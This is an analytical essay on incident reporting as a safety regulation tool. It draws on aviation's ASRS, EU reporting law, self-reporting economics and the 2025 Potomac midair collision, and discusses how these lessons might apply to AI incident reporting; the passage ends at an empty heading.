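# Incident reporting as a regulatory tool for hazardous technologies, from aviation to AI

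## What an incident reporting regime is and what its numbers can mean

An incident reporting regime is a set of rules under which people who know that a hazardous technology has failed, or nearly failed, tell an authority about it. Reporting may be mandatory or voluntary. Airlines, nuclear plants, hospitals, railways and drug makers have worked under such rules for decades, and lawmakers in the European Union and some American states have now adopted similar rules for artificial intelligence. The authority may be a regulator, an investigation board or a neutral body with no power to punish. After receiving a report, it may warn other operators, open an inquiry, change a rule, fine someone or do nothing.

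Testing before use mostly finds the failures that the testers thought of. The rest appear in service, often to a single crew or hospital ward, and other operators cannot learn from a failure they never hear about. The World Alliance for Patient Safety's *Adverse event reporting*, a set of draft guidelines from 2005, argues that medical errors that look like one-off mishaps often share root causes, and that nobody sees the pattern until someone collects the cases.

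### Incidents, near misses and hazards

A loose carpet on a staircase is a hazard, a condition that could lead to an incident. If a visitor trips on it but grabs the banister in time, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the visitor falls and breaks a wrist, that is an incident, an event in which the regulated technology caused harm or failed in a way that the regime counts. Each regime decides which events count as incidents. It also sets a reporting threshold, the severity or type of event that must be reported. If landlords must report only broken bones, for example, they will not report a sprain.

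*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses slightly different terms. It counts near misses as incidents and calls the broken wrist a "harm event". It also adds a stage between the hazard and the near miss. A loose carpet in a locked, empty house is only a hazard, but once tenants move in it becomes a "situation", which could lead to an incident. The distinction matters in practice because someone has to look for a hazard, by inspecting the stairs or testing an AI model for dangerous abilities, whereas a near miss or an injury can come to light through its effects.

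Near misses matter because they are much more common than harmful events. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of the reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that near misses outnumber harmful events by up to 300 to 1. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow similar proportions, but if they do, a regime that collects only injury reports misses most of the evidence.

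There is no settled definition of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that policy definitions, such as that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tend to require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. The paper found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. It also raises the problem of how to count repeated events. If one model gives the same dangerous advice to ten thousand people, one regime could defensibly record one incident and another could record ten thousand.

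### Learning against accountability

People want incident reports to support learning and accountability. Learning means that whoever runs the same equipment can avoid the same failure, and accountability means that whoever caused the harm has to correct it or pay for it. These goals call for opposite arrangements, even though both seem to be reasons to collect as many reports as possible.

Suppose a nurse misreads a label and gives the wrong dose. If a reporting system is meant for learning, its designers need her to describe exactly what she saw and did, including her mistake, so they promise not to punish her, keep her name confidential and send the report to a body that cannot fine anyone. A regulator who wants to hold someone accountable needs her name and evidence that will withstand a challenge. But a nurse who suspects that the regulator will see her report writes less, or nothing.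 Wei and Heim looked at nine safety-critical industries in the United States and concluded that systems serving both goals are rare, and that a government that wants both may have to build two systems. They cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports, though this measures physicians' fears more directly than their behavior.

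Accountability is still worth keeping as a goal of incident reporting. Kesari (2023) studied American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, and found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. This may be because firms, knowing they would have to report any breach, took more care before one happened.

The best-known attempt at a compromise is just culture, the rule that honest mistakes go unpunished but gross negligence and intentional wrongdoing do not. The idea is older than the name, as shown by a 1940 notice from a factory building Hurricane fighters, which the British trade union Prospect reproduces. In it, management promised to treat a fault leniently if the workman revealed it, and warned that concealing one could have serious consequences for him, "not to mention the pilot". European aviation law now contains a formal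 version in Regulation 376/2014, which protects front-line staff for actions that fit their experience and training, but not for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The practical reason, according to the Luxembourg government's *Just Culture* page, is that the authorities will generally hear of these events only if the staff involved report them.

The same regulation makes some reports compulsory, leaves others voluntary, and requires de-identification, the removal of names and details that would reveal who reported. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) treats this as proof that a legal duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment of the reporter, and suggests something similar for the EU's AI Act. The claim about aviation seems right, although the European Commission's review of the regulation singled out just culture as a source of difficulty. One difficulty is inherent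 in just culture, because people have to guess, before they report a mistake, whether it will later be judged honest. The suggestion about the AI Act is less convincing. The aviation rule was written with pilots, controllers and mechanics in mind, but the AI Act puts its duty on providers, which are mostly companies. It is not obvious what it would mean for a company to make an honest mistake in keeping with its training.

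A different remedy is to keep the institutions separate. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation reporting depends on the separation of airlines, regulators and accident investigators, and that without it operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Wei and Heim note that some agencies may avoid soliciting reports because a rising number can make the agency look as if it has failed. This is partly why American pilots can send their confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them.

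### Seven design choices

The tension between learning and accountability runs through almost every detail of a regime. Wei and Heim break the details down into seven choices.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learning; accountability |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outside experts, employees, companies or governments report; a company, a private database, a regulator or a non-regulating agency receives |
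| Type of event | Safety; rights; security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Compulsion | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous |
| What happens after a report | Sharing with trusted parties; publication; audit or investigation; regulatory action |

Mandatory systems usually require companies to report severe harm to a regulator and back this requirement with penalties. Voluntary systems more often collect reports of near misses from individuals and promise them some protection. A designer can combine features of the two, but some combinations discourage reporting, such as a voluntary system that sends reports directly to an agency with the power to fine.

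The receiver of a confidential report knows who wrote it but does not disclose the name, so an analyst can call the reporter for more details. An anonymous report has no known author, which protects the reporter better but makes follow-up difficult or impossible. The type of event affects what the receiver can safely do with a report. Other operators need to hear about a safety hazard, but publishing a security weakness may let an attacker exploit it before anyone has fixed it.

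The choice of receiver can determine whether reports arrive at all. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency. A regulator that relies on consumers to contact it directly will miss most of the problems they report.

There is wide agreement that AI needs incident reporting but much less on what the term means, and many people who call for it have not specified how it would work. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles on the subject against their seven choices and found that three addressed all of them. Twenty-one did not address whether reporters would be anonymous, 18 whether reporting would be compulsory, and 14 how reports would be used.

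### The case for several channels

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, offers a fairly complete proposal. It compares reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity and argues that mandatory, voluntary and public reporting each fail when used alone. Mandatory reporting catches only what lawmakers thought to include, which is a handicap for a technology that keeps failing in new ways. Voluntary reporting, for which the paper's example is healthcare, brings in few reports because organisations have little reason to file them. Public reporting, by citizens, journalists and watchdogs, picks up novel harms, but there is no assurance that it picks up all or even most of them.

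They propose running all three at once. A single authority would set a minimum list of facts that every report must contain, and individual agencies would adapt it to their own fields. (A January 2025 follow-up from CSET sets out what the list should contain.) An independent agency would investigate the causes of major incidents. They also suggest exploring automatic recorders for AI systems, similar to aircraft flight recorders.

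Evidence from bird strikes supports the basic idea. A study that Wei and Heim describe estimates that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's systems. One central channel supplies most reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff are the only source for 7% of the total, and they add detail to another 7% that others also reported.

Setting up a voluntary reporting channel does not guarantee that companies will use it. When the American railway regulator copied aviation's confidential scheme, 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Reporting channels can also multiply easily without coordination. American cybersecurity had reached at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates. Dixon and Frase anticipate this lack of coordination and want one authority to set the common minimum, but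 they offer less to address low participation.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate of accidents

New channels also change the numbers. If a government opens a public hotline in March and reports double by December, the technology may be no more dangerous than it was. A report exists only if someone noticed the event, recognised it as reportable and then filed it:

reports = events × share noticed × share recognised as reportable × share filed

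The capture rate is the share of reportable events that reach the system, and it equals the three shares multiplied together. Here are two years in the same hypothetical industry.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 800 |
| Noticed | 60%, leaving 600 | 80%, leaving 640 |
| Recognised as reportable | 50%, leaving 300 | 60%, leaving 384 |
| Filed | 40%, leaving 120 | 60%, leaving about 230 |

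In the second year, events fell by a fifth but reports nearly doubled, because the capture rate rose from 12% to about 29%. The reverse can also happen. If a third year has 1,200 events, and people notice half, recognise 40% of those and report 30% of the ones they recognise, they file 72 reports. That is the fewest of the three years, although the industry is more dangerous than in either earlier year. Taking comfort from the low count would be false assurance, meaning confidence in safety that comes from a system that is not detecting the danger.

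Each share changes for different reasons. The share of incidents noticed depends on monitoring, and automated monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The share of incidents recognised as reportable depends on definitions, which can leave room for gaming, or meeting the letter of a duty while withholding what it was meant to reveal. Wei and Heim recount that when American rules left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers told the road safety regulator that the problems were not safety-related. One of them later recalled cars for those same problems. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then kept quiet about thefts in which the thief also took the encryption key. In the states that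 closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Even a perfect count of events does not give a rate without a denominator, the amount of activity in which the events took place, such as the number of flights, patients, miles or model runs. *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, opens with the figure of more than 10,000 AI safety incidents recorded by news outlets since 2014. The figure shows that AI systems fail often enough for governments to want to hear about it. It cannot show whether they fail more often per use than in 2014, because nobody knows how many uses there were. Dixon and Frase illustrate the growth of AI incidents with a chart of the cumulative total by year, but a cumulative total cannot fall, however safe the technology becomes.

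Self-driving cars are a rare case in which an outsider can check an incident database against a mandatory count. California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles driven, so the state has both a count and the denominator needed to calculate a rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this record with the AI Incident Database. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a strong correlation.

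Between December 2020 and November 2024, the raw number of incidents stayed about flat, while the number per million miles drifted downwards. They conclude from this that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the volume of incidents. I would be more careful with the decline itself, because its p-value is 0.27, which means that if the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least that strong about a quarter of the time.

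The contents of reports can support learning even when too few incidents are reported to show a reliable trend. One well-written account of a loose carpet is enough to get it fixed, even if most people who trip on it never tell the landlord. WHO's *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems* (2020) takes roughly this position, calling the data very valuable provided that readers examine its properties and draw conclusions with caution. To learn whether the technology is getting safer, a regulator needs a second count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, and a measure of activity to divide it by.

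### When silence is cheaper

That leaves the share filed. Consider a firm that knows it has had a reportable incident and looks only at its own costs. Reporting costs it something: a penalty, perhaps, plus an investigation, bad publicity and lawsuits. Concealment costs nothing unless someone finds out, and then it costs more. The firm reports when

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost of being caught concealing

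If reporting an incident costs a firm $2 million and being caught concealing it costs $10 million, the expected costs are equal when the chance of discovery is 20%. Below that, the firm stays silent. At a 10% chance, for instance, concealment costs it $1 million on average, half as much as reporting.

A regulator can try to raise the right-hand side with more inspections or heavier penalties for concealment, but inspections are expensive, and penalties are limited by what the firm can pay. The alternative is to reduce the penalty for those who come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), the standard analysis of this option, shows that, up to a point, the regulator can do this without losing any deterrence.

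In their basic model, each person decides whether to commit an act that benefits him and harms others. The authority examines people with probability *p*, each examination costs it money, and anyone it catches pays a sanction *s*. Someone who weighs only the average outcome commits the act if his benefit is at least the expected sanction, *ps*. Now suppose people can confess, pay a smaller but certain sanction *r*, and avoid examination. They will confess if *r* is no greater than *ps*, so the authority sets *r* equal to *ps*. The expected sanction is unchanged, so the same people are deterred, but those who commit the act now confess and the authority no longer spends money examining them. The argument also holds when harm is a matter of chance and people report the harm itself, as when a factory reports a spill.

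With a full sanction of $10 million and a 20% chance of discovery, the right penalty for a firm that reports is $2 million, a discount of 80%. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty should be $500,000, a discount of 95%. The harder an event is to detect, the larger the discount has to be. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual discounts were often too small to induce reporting, which they gave as one reason people stay silent. Other people stay silent because they underestimate the chance or size of the punishment, do not realise that what they did was reportable, or know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught.

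The model has limits when the aim is to learn from incidents. It leaves out the value of what other operators learn from a report. If that value is large, a deeper discount than the model's may be justified, but reducing the penalty for reporting below *ps* also makes the harmful act itself cheaper. The model also assumes that the authority controls the cost of reporting, when often it controls only part of it. Suppose the $2 million in the example comes entirely from publicity and lawsuits, with no fine. At a 10% chance of discovery, the firm would still be better off staying silent even if the regulator promised never to punish firms that report. Confidentiality, a rule that keeps reports out of court, or enough inspection to raise the chance of discovery above 20% might lead it to report.

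Heavier penalties for concealment would also encourage reporting, but only of events the firm knows about. Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms may deliberately keep fewer documents if they fear those documents will be used against them in court. A firm that responds to tougher enforcement this way may report a larger share of the incidents it notices while noticing fewer incidents overall.

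## Confidential reports by pilots and controllers, and the 2025 collision at Washington

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the world's largest confidential reporting system, and people who design such systems for other industries often begin by studying it. It collects accounts of incidents, near misses and hazards from American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA runs the system, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and operates the country's air traffic control, funds it but does not normally learn who wrote the reports.

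### The warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Washington Dulles airport. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and went down to their final approach altitude too early. The aircraft hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all seven crew members and 85 passengers, according to Flying magazine.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night and narrowly missed the mountain. They discovered the error after landing and reported it to a new internal scheme. According to NASA, United encouraged its crews to report safety problems anonymously through this scheme. United then warned all its pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard of the danger because airlines had no channel for passing on such warnings.

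*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records that after the crash the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, recommended that the FAA set up an incident reporting system. The FAA did so in the spring of 1975 and promised, on the original form, not to discipline people who reported a covered incident within five days. But pilots had to send the form to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to a NASA paper from about 2002, *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the FAA quickly recognised that its enforcement role would keep people from trusting the scheme, and asked NASA to take it over. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and it wanted the reports for its research on human error. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

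Poor communication between airlines was only one of the problems behind the crash of TWA 514. The NTSB's report also listed as a contributing factor the FAA's failure to clear up confusion over air traffic terminology, even though the agency had known about the confusion for several years. With a national reporting system, TWA's pilots could have learned of the danger in the approach, but the FAA would have learned little new about the terminology.

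### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot misreads an altitude and climbs 500 feet higher than the controller allowed, but nobody is hurt. The pilot has ten days to send NASA a report, counted from the violation or from the date when he knew or should have known of it.

If the FAA later learns of a reported mistake from radar, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his certificate. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, this waiver of penalties does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that reveals a lack of qualification or competence. It also excludes anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

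Once the report arrives, NASA processes it in several steps:

1. Two analysts screen it within five working days, looking for urgent hazards and deciding how much further analysis it needs.
2. They group it with any other reports of the same event. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the pilot.
3. NASA removes identifying details and returns the top strip of the form, which carries the pilot's name and the date of receipt. He keeps the strip as proof that he reported on time.
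4. Reports chosen for full analysis enter a public database in de-identified form, and NASA destroys the originals.

Under early rules, the FAA had 45 days after an incident to ask NASA whether anyone had filed a timely report about it. Now pilots can keep the returned strip as evidence that they filed, and produce it only if they need it.

Filing a report does not expose the pilot to the FAA, but it protects him from a penalty if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. This protection is most useful for mistakes that a controller or radar may already have recorded, so the database probably overrepresents them relative to mistakes that only the crew could know about. The FAA acknowledges that some people report to reduce their own blame, though it says this is becoming less common as trust grows. The waiver cuts the fine to zero, a larger reduction than is optimal in Kaplow and Shavell's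 basic model, but the five-year condition limits how often a careless pilot can benefit.

When analysts find a hazard that needs attention, NASA cannot order a fix, but it alerts whoever can make one. It sends Alert Bulletins for urgent matters and "For Your Information" notices for lesser ones, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. In 2023, reports about a confusing area of pavement at Los Angeles led the airport to promise a larger painted X, placed nearer the runway edge. After another alert, the FAA arranged to correct two of its charts, which showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

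Other reports reach pilots through *Callback*, a monthly newsletter that reprints excerpts with the identifying details removed. A pilot who reads how another pilot nearly ran out of runway can change his own habits without waiting for the FAA to write a rule. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that the newsletter gets more than 1.5 million reads a year.

### Ten thousand reports a month

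ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now usually receives more than 10,000, and it has collected over 2.3 million in all. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the 8,846 reports, while controllers sent 266 and mechanics 260.

Those figures are a very poor measure of how dangerous flying is. NASA's *ASRS* paper warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, "although they are sometimes treated as such". NASA also tells users of the *ASRS Database Online* that it does not check whether the accounts are true. Even honest, experienced witnesses can get the facts wrong. The FAA notes that senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data.

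A change in reporting rules can affect the number of reports more than a change in safety does. After the FAA gave controllers a protected reporting scheme of their own, their share of reports to ASRS rose from about 1% to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation. The amount of air traffic also affects the number of reports. ASRS received 107,879 in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced flying.

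People tend to interpret both rises and falls in the number of reports as good news. When reports rose in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb, an aviation news site. That may be right, but more traffic or more danger could also explain the increase. The Air Charter Safety Foundation was more careful when reports to its own scheme fell in the first half of 2025. It said that safety might have improved, or that employees might have stopped taking part (AIN, 2025).

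The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) starts with fatal accidents per unit of air travel as a measure of safety. Fatal accidents are hard to hide, and airlines keep good records of how much they fly. But fatal airline accidents are now so rare that the rate can stay at zero for years while a hazard grows. Incident reports are supposed to reveal such hazards, but they help only if someone studies what they describe and acts on it.

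### Europe's legal duty to report

European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires captains, controllers, maintenance staff and several other groups to report a detailed list of important events. The list includes near collisions and cases in which the crew receives a cockpit warning to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

A pilot must report a listed event within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, normally to the airline. The airline then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. It must also analyse the event, and if it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the pilot's report and, in principle, final results within three months. The authority monitors what the airline does and can require it to do more.

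ASRS has no comparable duty to follow up. An airport that receives an alert from NASA may fix the problem, explain why no fix is needed or ignore the alert. However, American pilots can bypass their employers, whereas European pilots usually report to theirs by name.

The European regulation's just culture clause is meant to make up for this. Governments must not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they know about only because someone reported them, and employers must not use a report to penalise the person who made it. The protection does not cover gross negligence or wilful violations, and national criminal law takes precedence over it. A pilot therefore has to trust his employer and the authorities to apply the clause fairly. Reporting to ASRS requires less trust, because NASA destroys the reporter's name before anyone at the FAA can ask for it.

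Some reporting is compulsory in the United States, as it is in Europe. American controllers must report certain events, including suspected losses of the required separation between aircraft, by the end of their shift. Many airlines also run protected schemes in which managers, the union and the FAA review pilots' reports together. By the 2020s, information about one close call near an American airport could reach half a dozen systems.

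### Investigators who do not write the rules

Accident investigation is also separate from regulation. The NTSB determines why a crash happened and recommends changes, but it cannot write aviation rules, license pilots or fine airlines. Under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, the sole objective of such investigations is to prevent accidents, and they should not apportion blame. European law also requires investigators to be independent of aviation authorities.

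Accident investigators are separate from the regulator mainly because the regulator may have helped to cause the accident. It approves aircraft, certifies airlines and sets procedures, and in the United States the regulator, the FAA, also employs the controllers. An FAA investigation of TWA 514 would have had to judge the FAA's own terminology. Witnesses are also likely to speak more freely to people who cannot take away their licences.

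The NTSB's independence limits its power. Once it has published its recommendations, it can only press others to accept them. In a statement attached to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), Board chair Jennifer Homendy gave the example of two earlier airline disasters, in 2001 and 2009, that led the Board to issue 40 recommendations. The Board later closed 13 of those addressed to the FAA as unacceptable, meaning the FAA had not done what the Board asked.

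### Has any of this made flying safer?

Flying became much safer in the decades after ASRS opened. There is good evidence that the reports led to specific fixes, but much weaker evidence that they reduced the number of crashes.

In its first quarter, ASRS received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts. According to Billings, the NASA researcher who helped found it, the FAA and others replied to 108 of the alerts and were acting on 70, more than half of the total. A few of these actions may have prevented accidents, but NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

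NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to broader changes, including training that teaches crews to work together and a 1981 rule against distracting activities during critical phases of flight. These claims are plausible, since such a database should contain repeated stories of distracted or silent co-pilots. But they come from the agency that runs the system, and accident investigations and laboratory research at the time supported the same changes.

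Other safety measures were introduced at about the same time. *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), published by ALPA, the largest American pilots' union, lists several that followed the same crash: mandatory alarms that warn crews when they are too close to the ground, standardised approach procedures and better training. The Flight Safety Foundation calls a later generation of those alarms one of the key contributors to the dramatic fall in fatal accidents. Because the alarms and ASRS were introduced together, a simple comparison of crashes before and after 1976 cannot separate their effects.

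Comparing countries might work better. Britain set up a similar confidential scheme in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997, so a researcher could check whether accident rates fell faster after each scheme began. But those countries were also buying safer aircraft, and a government that sets up a reporting scheme may be more attentive to safety in other ways.

The number of alerts has not kept up with the number of reports. NASA issued about one alert for every 11 reports in the system's first quarter of operation, but in February 2026 it issued 36 for 8,846 reports, or about one for every 250. Many reports may describe familiar mistakes or problems that an airline has already handled, so the lower rate need not mean that analysts are missing more hazards. But most reports now help, if at all, through the newsletter, research and searches of the database, and a search helps only if someone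 thinks to look for the right thing.

Many industries have copied aviation's confidential reporting model, although there is no firm evidence that it reduces crashes. NASA runs a version for American railways. Hospitals and fire services have built their own, and at least one scheme for AI incidents follows the same pattern. Nuclear operators developed a different kind of exchange, which they run themselves.

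### The collision of 29 January 2025

At 8:48 p.m., an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

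The jet was landing on runway 33, which the airport used for about 7% of arrivals when traffic was landing towards the north. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank that crossed beneath the approach to that runway. The route's maximum altitude was 200 feet. According to the NTSB's final report, a helicopter at that height over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and the gap would shrink if the helicopter drifted over the water.

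Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see the jets and keep clear of them, a practice called visual separation. That night the helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the traffic in sight, but he was probably looking at a different aircraft. The helicopter's altimeter also probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew thought they were below the altitude limit when they were above it. The jet's collision-avoidance system warned its crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before impact. But it does not tell a descending crew how to avoid a collision below 900 feet, because it would give too many false alarms near the ground.

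The Board listed the route first in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on earlier recommendations, as well as heavy reliance on visual separation.

### What the systems had already recorded

On 11 March 2025, while the investigation was still preliminary, Homendy announced that there had been 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. FlightGlobal quoted her as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, which made it sound as if pilots had sent in thousands of warnings.

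According to the final report, both figures instead come from radar tracks, which a computer can search whether or not anyone in the cockpit felt alarmed. The larger figure counts every time an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically. Many of those helicopter crews may have been watching the airplane and properly keeping clear of it, but the radar data do not show which ones.

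Airline pilots also filed 85 reports about close calls with helicopters near the airport. The matching number is a coincidence, as the two sets of 85 are separate and cover somewhat different periods. The table compares the main sources.

| Source | Period | What it held about the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Public |
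| FAA near-collision database | 1987–March 2021 | 30 near collisions, not all known to involve helicopters | Public until the FAA stopped updating it in 2021 |
| Airlines' own pilot schemes | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters | The airline concerned; pooled database |
| Controllers' voluntary scheme | January 2011–August 2023 | 26 reports of the same kind | FAA; pooled database |
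| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 reports of the same kind | FAA; pooled database |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | None | Army |
| Radar tracks | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 close approaches, 85 of them much closer | FAA; pooled database |

The pooled database is the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, or ASIAS. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details from airlines' data and combines the data for the FAA and the other participants. ASIAS had more than 250 participants in 2024.

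There were few reports, but they described the danger well. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, a pilot told ASRS that while landing from the other direction, his jet had flown over a helicopter about 300 feet below. Air traffic control had not warned him, and he suggested better separation between jets and helicopters along the river. Other ASRS reports mentioned helicopters above their permitted altitude, confusion around runway 33, and the strain on a controller handling helicopters and airplanes at once, all of which were present on the night of the crash.

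The number of these reports would have caused little concern. ASRS had received fewer than one a year on average. Controllers had filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airport's airspace, and only about one in 1,900 concerned a close call between a helicopter and an airplane.

ASIAS analysts compared the 15,214 close approaches in the radar count with the 944,179 commercial operations at the airport, a rate of one for every 62 operations. The 85 closest approaches amounted to about one for every 11,000 operations, which at such a busy airport still meant about two a month.

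The rate of collision-avoidance instructions misleadingly made Washington look safer than average. Collision-avoidance systems had told crews to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. The rate was low partly because the systems do not issue those instructions at the low altitudes where jets and helicopters met. ASIAS had noticed some collision risk farther out, near two bridges, but its collision-avoidance data covered little of what happened closer in. The systems still give milder traffic warnings there, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them.

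### Who knew what

The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which employs the controllers, could use almost every source in the table except the Army's, while the airlines and the Army knew much less. FAA officials acknowledged at the Board's hearing that the organization had nevertheless failed to identify the risk of a collision.

PSA Airlines reviewed its own pilots' reports and took part in ASIAS, but new data took three to six months to appear there, and the airline had no access to the FAA's radar analyses. The airline had identified Washington as one of its most complex airports, mainly because of hazards on the ground. The pilots' and controllers' unions sat on committees that reviewed individual reports, and neither union had seen a heightened risk of midair collision.

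The Army did not take part in ASIAS and did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes. Defence policy required such a programme, but an Army official testified that the Department had not funded it. The pilots' brigade had received no hazard reports of any kind from its pilots in the year before the crash. The Board examined radar data for 2024 and January 2025 and found that about half of the helicopter flights along the relevant stretch of Route 4 had gone above the altitude limit at least once, which the Army had not known.

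Army pilots made little use of the formal reporting system, but fear does not seem to have been the reason. They told investigators they were comfortable raising safety concerns with their superiors, and the Board found little sign of punishment. The Army units also had few people to read reports. The battalion's safety officer, himself a pilot, spent about a quarter of his safety work on aviation and the rest on ground safety and occupational health.

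The NTSB also had only limited access to the pooled data. A 2012 agreement lets it request ASIAS information only in connection with specific airline accidents, and the programme's executive board must approve each request and any publication. The NTSB could therefore request data about Washington after the collision, which killed 67 people, but it could not search the pooled data for dangerous airports beforehand. One defensible reason for the restriction is that airlines might share less if they expected their data to become public. In this case, though, confidentiality had extended beyond the names of people who admitted mistakes to data about where aircraft were flying.

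### Why nobody acted

Nobody had set a standard distance for what counted as a close encounter between aircraft. Different FAA systems used different distances, so analysts could not easily compare airports or follow one airport over time. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that the Board set up a special data group partly because the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones.

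The FAA had an automated system that identified risky encounters from radar data. It flagged 874 encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that extends past the crash. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during those years. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. If a helicopter pilot had agreed to keep the jet in sight, an encounter could be legal but still very dangerous. The FAA introduced a process for studying patterns in these encounters in 2022, but withdrew it for revision after three months and had not put it into general use by the time of the final report.

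The people who could have changed their behavior often did not hear about the encounters. When a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system triggers an alert in a jet, the helicopter's crew may never find out. One helicopter operator learned during the investigation that its aircraft had been triggering alerts, and it then changed its procedures. The FAA was free to tell the operator earlier but had no process for doing so.

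Some of this may be hindsight. Investigators knew the place and type of accident before they searched the data, and any busy airport will produce alarming numbers if someone counts the right encounters afterwards. The Board would need comparable counts for other airports to show that the radar data alone should have singled out Washington, and its report does not provide them.

The hindsight argument fails because the airport's own controllers had tried to reduce the danger before the crash. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013 near the site of the later crash, the controllers formed a working group with helicopter operators. The group proposed moving or eliminating the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport. Nothing came of the proposal, and members recalled getting no explanation from senior FAA managers. The group then asked for warnings on the helicopter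 chart at the most dangerous points, including the site of the later collision. The FAA refused because the term "hotspots" applied to ground movements and the chart's specification did not allow them.

The FAA's rules also required a yearly review of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of one for Washington. People with direct experience had turned what they knew into a specific proposal, but they lacked the authority to carry it out, and nobody with that authority had to give them a reasoned answer.

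Trust inside the control tower is harder to judge. Controllers said they were comfortable using their voluntary scheme, and they had filed 520 reports about the airport over about twelve years. But a former safety specialist, who would speak to investigators only after her retirement was final, said that mandatory reports went unfiled, that managers discouraged them because they made the tower "look bad", and that she faced retaliation for raising concerns. Both accounts could be true, since controllers may feel safe reporting their own small mistakes but be afraid to challenge how the tower is run. If managers did suppress mandatory reports, this was a familiar form of gaming, in which a lower count improves a facility's reputation and removes the evidence that it needs help.

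### What the Board recommended

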